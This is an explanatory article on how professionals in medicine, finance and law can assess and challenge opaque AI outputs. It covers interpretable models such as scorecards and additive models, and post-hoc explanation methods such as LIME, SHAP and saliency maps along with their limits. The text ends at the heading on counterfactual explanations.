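# How professionals in medicine, finance and law can understand and challenge AI they cannot audit

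## What professionals can and cannot see in the systems they use

Doctors, lenders and lawyers now work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that estimate a patient's risk, score a borrower or draft a legal argument. Most of them cannot examine these systems. The company that built the software usually keeps its design private, few clinicians or lawyers could understand the design if they had it, and many current systems perform a calculation too large for anyone to follow. Researchers call this opacity, meaning that a person who receives an output cannot find out why the system gave it. Professionals still act on these outputs and remain answerable for the results. The practical problem is whether they can notice a wrong output and get it corrected without seeing inside the system.

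A hospital physician may open a patient's record and find a red flag beside a score of 72 out of 100 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The screen may also list a few of the measurements behind the score, such as heart rate and white cell count. A radiologist might instead see a box around a faint shadow on a chest X-ray, with a probability next to it. Neither doctor can see how the software weighs the different measurements or parts of the image, which hospitals supplied the training data, or how often such a flag is false. The doctor answers to the patient for the treatment. How much of the blame the hospital or the manufacturer would share is less clear, and this bothers physicians. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, respondents ranked seven regulatory steps by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their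 willingness to adopt it. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, and 31% put them first.

A loan officer typically sees a three-digit credit score, the lender's cut-off and perhaps a short list of reasons, such as high balances on existing cards. The officer does not see the formula, the past borrowers' records it is based on, or how the lender treated similar applicants. The lender carries much of the responsibility. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, reiterated in October 2026 that firms using AI-supported tools remain responsible for consumer outcomes, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), interprets the FCA's message to mean that firms cannot outsource this responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors.

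Lawyers have the most to read, since a memo from a language model may run to several pages, with headings, quotations and case citations. They often cannot tell from the text alone whether the software retrieved a citation from a legal database or the model made up one that resembles a real case. They also cannot see the standing instructions that the vendor adds to every request. Whoever signs a court filing is responsible for it to the court and the client, and an ethics opinion that the D.C. Bar describes requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and cannot do.

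### How many professionals use AI

Surveys by professional bodies and regulators put AI use well above half in all three fields, although they count different things.

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% used at least one kind of AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says 81% of physicians use AI, but the chart in the survey report labels that figure "awareness or use", and it includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Physicians use AI mostly for reading and paperwork. While 39% use it for summaries of research and standards of care, 17% use it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and a doctor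 may not think of an alert in the hospital's record system as AI. Among respondents, 27% had received no training in AI from any source.

AI use among Texas lawyers rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), though one state cannot represent the whole profession. Of the lawyers who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular product made for legal work. Their most common use is legal research (53%), where an invented case does real damage.

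The figures for finance count firms, not the people who work in them. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth joint survey in October 2026, and 86% of the 196 firms that responded reported using AI, up from 75% in 2024. *AI In Financial Services* (Legal 500, 2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and that the results describe the participating firms rather than the sector. A separate government survey in early 2025 put adoption among financial and real estate firms at only 21%, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. Across the whole economy, larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, so survey results depend a good deal on which firms respond.

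### Predictive models and language models

The sepsis score and the credit score come from predictive models. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes (patients who did or did not develop sepsis, borrowers who did or did not repay) and fits a mathematical function that turns the facts of a case into a number or a category. The output is narrow, and someone with enough records can compare it with what later happened. A language model produces text. It is trained on very large collections of writing to estimate which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next, and then trained further to give useful answers. It writes a memo one fragment at a time, often choosing among likely fragments partly at random, so the same request can produce different memos. One memo may contain forty separate claims, of which thirty-eight are right. A hallucination is a statement or citation that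 is false, or that its source does not support. A hospital can ask a language model for a risk estimate, and many products combine both kinds of model, but the two kinds of output need different checks. The balance between them is also shifting. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56% of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey.

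### What each party can inspect

How opaque an AI system is depends on who is examining it. A professional AI system usually involves four parties, each with access to something the others lack.

| Role | Usually able to inspect | Usually unable to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (for example, the company that builds a sepsis score) | Code, training data, the trained model, its own test results | How the system performs in a particular ward or branch after the sale |
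| Deploying institution (hospital, bank, law firm) | The contract, the vendor's documents, its own records of outputs and outcomes | Training data and internal workings of a system it bought |
| Professional user (physician, loan officer, lawyer) | The output, the case file, evidence from outside the system | Error rates over many cases, unless the institution shares them |
| Person affected (patient, loan applicant, client) | The facts of their own life, and any notice or record that the law entitles them to | The system itself, and often the fact that anyone used one |

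An audit examines the system itself, including its data, design, code or behaviour over many cases. Only people near the top of this table have the access and skill to carry one out. Banks have a related practice called model validation, in which people independent of the developers test whether a model is sound and fit for its stated use.

Institutions tend to understand the AI systems they build better than the ones they buy. In the UK survey, Lewis Silkin reports, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed internally, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Bought systems made up 39% of all reported systems but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material to their business. For these highly material bought systems, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts, according to Legal 500. So a loan officer who asks the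 bank's own technology department how a purchased model works may well get only the supplier's account of it. Limited understanding was already common in the regulators' 2024 survey, in which nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

The person affected has the least access to the system but often knows the facts best. A credit applicant, for example, may know that she repaid a debt her credit file still lists as open. To use that knowledge, she needs to learn that the debt counted against her. In the United States, she can find out from the adverse action notice, a statement of reasons that a lender must provide when it refuses credit. She also needs someone with the power to reconsider the decision. Contestability is the ability of a user or an affected person to challenge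 an output and have it reconsidered on its merits.

### Why publishing the code would not be enough

Making companies disclose their algorithms, a common demand, would solve only part of the problem. Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, explained why in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), which traced opacity to three sources. The first is deliberate secrecy, which companies and states use to protect trade secrets or stop people from gaming the system. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill. The third is that machine learning optimises over a very large number of variables at once, while people reason with a small number of meaningful concepts.

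Even if a lender published everything about its credit model, a loan officer would be unable to read the files. An engineer would find a fairly short program that adjusts a set of numbers until the predictions fit the training data, and a second file containing the numbers themselves, perhaps millions of them. The model's behaviour depends almost entirely on those numbers. The engineer could recompute any applicant's score exactly but might still be unable to explain it in terms a lender would use, such as unstable income or too much debt. Burrell made the same point with a much smaller example, a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The network did not divide the task into steps such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed loop, the parts a person would use to describe a digit.

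Disclosure still helps, because it lets outside experts run tests that the developer never ran. Training can improve literacy. The mismatch is harder to remove, but one way is to choose an interpretable model from the start, which is simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation from input to output.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by several dozen researchers, distinguishes between what is opaque to developers, to domain experts and to lay users. Domain experts lack a scientific explanation. A cardiologist, for example, may follow every step of the arithmetic in a risk score but find no medical reason why one of the variables should count. In the paper's terms, the model is a black box to her, though not to the person who programmed it.

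### Explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

When nobody can read a model directly, developers often supply an explanation of why it gave a particular output. Afroogh and colleagues point out that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works rather than how the world works. An explanation of why the software gave a patient a high score is therefore not a diagnosis, though it is easy to mistake for one.

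Much of the research concerns post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output. Some list the inputs that mattered most. Others, called counterfactual explanations, describe how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, for example that the applicant would have passed with £3,000 less debt. Readers can easily confuse an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually produced the output, with its plausibility, the degree to which it sounds right to them.

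A system's explanation can be completely unrelated to how it produced its result. For example, a company might train a pneumonia detector at a hospital that uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. Portable images look slightly different, and very ill patients have pneumonia more often, so the model learns to respond to the type of machine. A second program then adds a sentence to each result: "High probability of pneumonia, increased density in the lower left lung." The radiologist finds this convincing because pneumonia looks like this. The image may even show some density, but the density had no effect on the score. If another hospital uses portable machines for every patient, the scores will go wrong, but the explanations will sound as convincing as before.

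To find the fault, someone would have to experiment on the model, for instance by masking the lower left lung and checking whether the score changes. The radiologist may have no way to do this, and reading the sentence more carefully would not reveal the fault.

Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that a post-hoc explanation must differ in some way from the model it explains, so it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If a simplified stand-in matched the model completely, it would be an interpretable version of that model and there would be nothing left to explain. The argument shows that no simplified account can be complete, but it is weaker against partial accounts. A claim that one input drove one result can be true, and a person with access to the model can test it, even if it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

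### Three grounds for relying on an output

A professional can have good reason to rely on a system that comes with no explanation. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, a psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, a practical dependence based on consistent performance and checkable outputs. People rely on many things they do not understand, such as medicines. The grounds for that reliance matter, and there are broadly three.

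Professionals can have three grounds for relying on an AI system. The first is understanding the system, which is realistic for an interpretable model and for some institutions that build their own. The second is verification, which means checking a single output against outside evidence, without looking inside the system. (Afroogh and colleagues use the word more broadly, for protocols by which domain experts test a system's predictions.) The third is trust in tests that other people have carried out. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of physicians called it important that a trusted entity validates a tool's safety and efficacy and monitors it over time. A vendor's assurance is a much weaker form of this third ground, because the vendor is vouching for its own product.

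People without adequate grounds for judging an AI output tend either to accept it when it is wrong (overreliance) or to reject it when it is right (underreliance). *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reviews research on experts who work with AI, such as doctors who use it to screen biopsy results. It concludes that these experts tend either to over-rely on opaque systems or to refuse them. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence warrants.

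Test results and verification of individual outputs cannot replace each other. Even if a test over ten thousand cases shows that a model is right 95% of the time, a physician still needs evidence about her patient to judge whether the model is right in this case. How easily a professional can get such evidence depends on the task. A lawyer can look up and read a cited case in a few minutes. A radiologist can study the shadow inside the box, but without a biopsy or a later scan the answer may stay uncertain. Risk scores are the hardest to verify because they concern the future, and acting on them changes that future. If the physician gives antibiotics and sepsis never develops, the score may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked. A lender that turns an applicant away does not find out whether she would have repaid the loan. The loan officer can still check the input by confirming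 that the income, debts and payment history on file belong to the applicant and are up to date.

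## Models simple enough to read

If a lender uses an interpretable model, the loan officer can check the facts on file and see how much each one counted. Most interpretable models are made for tabular data, meaning records in rows and columns. They include scorecards, short rule lists and generalized additive models.

### Scorecards and rule lists

A scorecard gives points for each fact about a case and adds them up. The scorecard and applicant below are invented.

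| Factor | Points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| Credit utilization (share of available credit in use) | 60 | 150 | 90 |
| Account age | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Recent inquiries (credit checks by lenders) | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 500 | 200 |

The lender's cut-off is 350, so the applicant falls 50 points short. Full marks for account age and inquiries would have added only 30 points. She lost the most points on credit utilization. If her file still lists a card balance that she has paid off, and correcting it raises her utilization score from 60 to 110, she passes. The lender can also use the lost points to identify the reasons for denial that US law requires it to give her. The officer cannot judge from the scorecard alone whether utilization should be worth 150 points, because that requires records of many borrowers.

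People have drawn up scorecards by hand for about a century, but software can now choose the points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a collaborator who spent months on a medical scorecard, adding and removing variables and rounding the results. An algorithm can instead search for whole-number points that fit past cases well while using few factors.

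The same approach produces rule lists. One algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises this sum:

share of past cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ. At 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. From criminal records in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a complete model of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

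- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

Rudin compares this list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, yet the two had similar rates of correct and false predictions on the Florida data. A defence lawyer can read the list and object that it treats men and women differently, and a judge can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that. A short list also reduces the chance of typing errors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain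 at least one mistake.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points of a scorecard with a curve for each input. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient dies, the formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the probability of the outcome, and the left-hand side is its log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is the baseline for an average patient. Each x is an input, such as age or temperature, and each f is the curve that turns that input into an amount of risk. Because the model only adds the curves together, a reader can see the full effect of age on the score from the age curve alone.

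*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted such a model to pneumonia patients. A baseline risk of about 10% gives a β₀ of −2.2. Being 86 adds about 0.35 to the score, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else about the patient changes the score, the total is −0.85, which converts to a 30% risk of death. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age subtracts 0.27 and the risk is 19%.

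Some effects depend on two inputs. Cancer, for example, raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The model therefore also includes terms for ten pairs of inputs, and a reader can view each term as a coloured grid.

### The asthma curve

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The project also tested a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

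Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. But when the researchers asked them about the rule linking asthma with survival, they thought it probably reflected a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that produced the pattern.

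The project rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression, a simpler additive model in which every curve is a straight line. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, but they worried about similar errors that nobody could see. They seem to have been right. The curves of the 2015 model, fitted to records from 9,847 patients, showed the asthma effect again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

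A clinician who sees the asthma curve can take the asthma term out of the sum for the patient in front of her and decide on admission without it. She can also report the problem to the people who maintain the model, who can set the curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Setting it to zero leaves the average prediction unchanged, because each curve averages zero across the training patients. Redrawing it is harder because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment, so someone has to use medical judgment to choose the new value.

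Whether the curve needs correcting depends on how the model is used. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the uncorrected model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the danger, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Predicting that they would live therefore improved the model's score.

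### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because post-hoc explanations of opaque models may not match what the models computed. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data whose variables have a clear meaning. The usual objection is that opaque models are more accurate, and *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website, describes a difficult choice between simpler, less accurate models and powerful ones that nobody can read.

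One of her examples is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. In another project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting those errors.

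Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. Because a dataset is finite, many models may fit it almost equally well while making different predictions about individual people. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

This argument makes simple, accurate models likely but does not prove that one exists for a given dataset, and finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time. It also means that if two equally accurate models disagree about a borrower, her loan depends on which one the bank happened to choose. Reading the chosen model will not show which one is right about her.

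Rudin proposes a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Recent comparisons of accuracy

In recent benchmarks, readable models are less accurate on average than more complex ones. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that *TabArena* (2025) compared methods on 51 datasets selected from 1,053 candidates. The benchmark's readable entry was the explainable boosting machine, a descendant of the pneumonia model. After tuning, it scored 1,292 on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees, scored 1,532. On the usual Elo scale, that 240-point gap means LightGBM would win about 80% of head-to-head comparisons.

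Elo ratings count wins but not their size, and the differences in error were smaller than the ratings suggest. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. These reductions are relative, so an error of 0.100 cut by 14.4% becomes about 0.086.

Opaque models have improved since then. Tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from new tables, top the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods on the same 51 datasets. Additive models have been strongest on small datasets, where *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes them as competitive with neural networks. But *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's report on its own foundation model, ranks a version of that model first on the 36 smallest datasets too.

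The average result may not hold for a particular hospital or bank. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs ranked patients slightly better than two opaque methods made of many decision trees. Its AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.857, against 0.846 and 0.849. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it practically tied with the best opaque method, at 0.783. Benchmarks also keep the data fixed, so they don't measure the gains Rudin made by correcting the data.

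Choosing among readable models also takes work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, without opaque models for comparison. When the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as default or repayment, no stable ranking emerged, and the features of a dataset did not help to predict which method would do best, so a lender has to try several. These results do not contradict Rudin's claim that the trade-off is not inevitable, but a buyer cannot assume that a readable model will be as accurate as an opaque one. Following her milder proposal, buyers can ask vendors how accurate the best readable model was on the same data.

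### Images and free text

The inputs to a model that reads X-rays are pixels, and a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for each one. Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adds up the similarities. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, and it was about as accurate as the opaque network it was built from. But it also learns how to measure similarity, so a reader can see that it matched two patches but not which property they share.

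Readable models are even harder to use with free text. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that Rudin's advice assumed a choice that many fields no longer have, since "One cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree." He proposes that the language model read the documents but not make the decision. For a benefits claim, it would extract facts such as income and residency and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities. Experts would specify the network in advance, and a claimant could dispute a particular link. The design has not been tested at large scale, and Leonelli calls the translation from text to variables its least certain part. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network will make a valid calculation from the wrong income.

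### Whether readers catch the mistakes

Being able to read a model does not guarantee that people notice its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which they asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight, but the predictions were the same on nearly every apartment. The simplest version was:

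price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula works well for ordinary apartments but overvalues bathrooms. It values an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet at $1,516,000. The researchers wanted to know who would lower this estimate.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula corrected the price less than those who did not (p = 0.003, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if showing the formula had no effect). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

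In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the formula disappeared. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout, so they warned half of the 800 people in the fourth experiment that the apartment was unusual. The warning led people to correct the model more. Without it, people who saw the formula did worse again than those who did not, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly.

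The participants were not professionals, and the experiments covered one kind of model and one task. A cardiologist reading a curve for blood pressure may do better. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that showing users the whole model will help them catch its errors.

The researchers themselves used the formula to design the test apartments, because the weight on bathrooms showed them where the model would go wrong. The doctors in the pneumonia project also had time to discuss a suspicious rule at a meeting, but a clinician on a ward has a patient waiting and may have a far larger model to read. The hospital readmission model has 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six that raised each patient's risk most. Such a list would never include a faulty term that lowers the risk, as asthma did in the pneumonia model, so someone has to read the whole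 model before the hospital uses it.

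## Explanations computed for an opaque model

A post-hoc explanation might be a bar chart of the facts that raised a loan applicant's risk score, or a patch of colour over an X-ray. The four common kinds are local surrogates, Shapley values, heat maps and counterfactual explanations. Most are computed by changing the input, rerunning the model and recording how the output changes.

An invented loan applicant shows how the methods differ. She uses most of her available credit and has missed a payment. The lender's model gives these risks of default to her and to three people who match her in every other way:

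| Credit utilization | Missed payment | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 10% (baseline) |
| High | No | 14% |
| Low | Yes | 12% |
| High | Yes | 30% (the applicant) |

The two facts add 20 percentage points to the risk together, but only 4 and 2 points separately. The lender refuses anyone above 15%. The loan officer sees the 30% and an explanation, but not the other three rows.

### Local surrogates

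LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one output by fitting a simple model that imitates the opaque one on similar cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, since it only has to submit inputs and read outputs. It takes four steps:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a document, patches of an image or facts about an applicant.
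2. Make thousands of variants by removing parts at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the opaque model on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to those outputs, giving most importance to the variants closest to the original.

In the last step, LIME chooses the weights that make this quantity, added up over all the variants, as small as possible:

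closeness to the original × (opaque model's output − simple model's output)²

LIME gives the user a short list of words, image patches or facts, each with a weight for or against the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain an output from a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variants of the input. They also tested LIME on models simple enough to read, where they knew which inputs mattered, and it found more than 90% of those inputs.

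The weights depend on how LIME measures closeness. If it counts all four rows of the table equally, it gives the loan applicant 11 points for high utilization and 9 for the missed payment. If it almost ignores the row that differs from her in both facts, the weights become 18 and 16. Both results are calculated correctly. They differ because a weighted sum cannot reproduce an effect that appears only when two facts occur together, so its weights depend on which rows it fits most closely. When LIME counts the rows equally, its weighted sum also predicts a risk of 26.5% for the applicant, while the lender's model predicts 30%. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this kind of mismatch and showing it to the user.

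LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance, because it picks its variants at random. Its inventors considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that the sampling creates uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the rule for dividing it from game theory, where the same rule splits a group's winnings among the players. Suppose we start from the 10% baseline and add the loan applicant's two facts one at a time. Each fact's contribution depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages it over both orders.

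| Order | Added by high utilization | Added by missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| Missed payment first | 30 − 12 = 18 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 11 | 9 |

The user sees a bar chart that starts at 10%, adds 11 points for high utilization and 9 for the missed payment, and ends at 30%. For any number of inputs, the share of input i is:

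φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs without i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every such group. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half.

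Lundberg and Lee showed that only these shares meet three conditions: they add up to the prediction, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates them from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, estimates them by running LIME's last step with a particular set of weights.

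Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps, usually with values from other people's records. If it ignores how the inputs relate to each other, it may test applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years at the same employer. If it uses only records that resemble the known facts, the shares change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

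The choice of baseline also matters. In a simpler model where every point of utilization adds 0.2 points of risk, an applicant's 50% utilization adds 2 points to her risk compared with a group that averages 40%, but subtracts 2 points compared with a group that averages 60%. The bar in the chart changes direction even though the applicant and the model are the same. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies using such methods report these choices.

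### Why a share is not an effect

Paying down her cards would lower the applicant's risk by 18 points, to 12%, and she would qualify under the lender's limit of 15%. But a loan officer who sees "+11 points" beside high utilization may well assume that the risk would fall by only 11 points, to 19%, and might tell her that paying down her cards will not help. Similarly, the missed payment has a share of 9 points, but removing it would lower the risk by 16.

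The mistake is easy to make because the shares add up to a total, like the points on a scorecard, where changing one factor's points changes the total by exactly that amount. But most of this applicant's extra risk comes from two facts in combination, so removing either one removes the risk that comes from having both. The removal effects, 18 and 16 points, add up to 34, although there are only 20 points to divide.

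A share of zero can also mislead. Suppose high utilization lowers the risk from 10% to 6% for people with no missed payment, but raises it from 20% to 24% for people with one. The average effect is zero, yet an applicant with high utilization and a missed payment could cut her risk by 4 points by using less credit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

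Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem applies to a general class of methods. In these methods, the inputs' shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and each input is treated separately when the model has no interactions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both belong to this class. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the way from the baseline to the case.

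If a model has a single input, and an applicant's risk is 15% against an average of 10%, the input's share has to be 5 points, because nothing else can account for the gap. The share is the same whether raising the input slightly would raise or lower her risk, so she cannot use it to decide which way to change the input. The proof for models with many inputs shows that, for any share and any behaviour near the case, a flexible enough class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable complexity, contains a model with both. Someone who has only the shares therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output.

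A method that isn't guaranteed to work for every possible model might still work on real ones. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used the shares to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output responded much to that input, then changed the inputs to check. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

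They propose running the model again with the input changed. For the loan applicant, a single run with low utilization gives the answer of 12%. Other questions take far more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output does not change too abruptly. A developer can easily do this, but a radiologist usually cannot run the model even once on an altered image.

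### Heat maps over images

A heat map colours the parts of an image according to how much they mattered to an output. The software needs the image, the trained network and the finding to explain, such as pneumonia. The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how much the pneumonia score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, does a similar calculation for a late layer of the network, where each unit covers a larger region of the image, so the user sees a few smooth patches of colour over the X-ray instead of the scattered dots of a gradient map.

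Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network, which memorised the wrong labels and could only guess on new images. They give the example that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations would reveal nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

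Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any trained model. With Integrated Gradients, random weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the prediction, but the shape of the bird in the photograph was still recognizable. A doctor judges a heat map by eye, so a map that traces the outline of the lungs will look sensible whatever the network has learned.

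*FedXCrop* (2026) found the same weakness in SmoothGrad, another popular method, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. It repeated the weight test on a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 apple images. It compared the maps by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order the pixels identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. After the researchers randomized the final classifying layer, the correlation with the original map was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad had been better at pointing to the diseased spots, so anyone who chose between the two on that basis would have picked the method that depended less on what the model had learned.

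A heat map that passes the weight test may still be incomplete. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used artificial datasets whose answers follow logical rules, so they knew what information a correct classification required. None of the methods they analysed captured all of that information in every scenario. Other researchers have also found important shortcomings in the test's approach of randomizing a network from the output end, so *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which applies the test to new heat-map methods, treats it only as a complementary check.

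One possible repair is to change the network instead of the explanation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Its explanation maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomized its weights.

Even a faithful map shows only which part of the image influenced the network. If it highlights the lower left lung, the network may have responded to fluid, an old scar or a cable lying across the patient's chest. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and that a list of active pixels does not show this.

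### Counterfactual explanations

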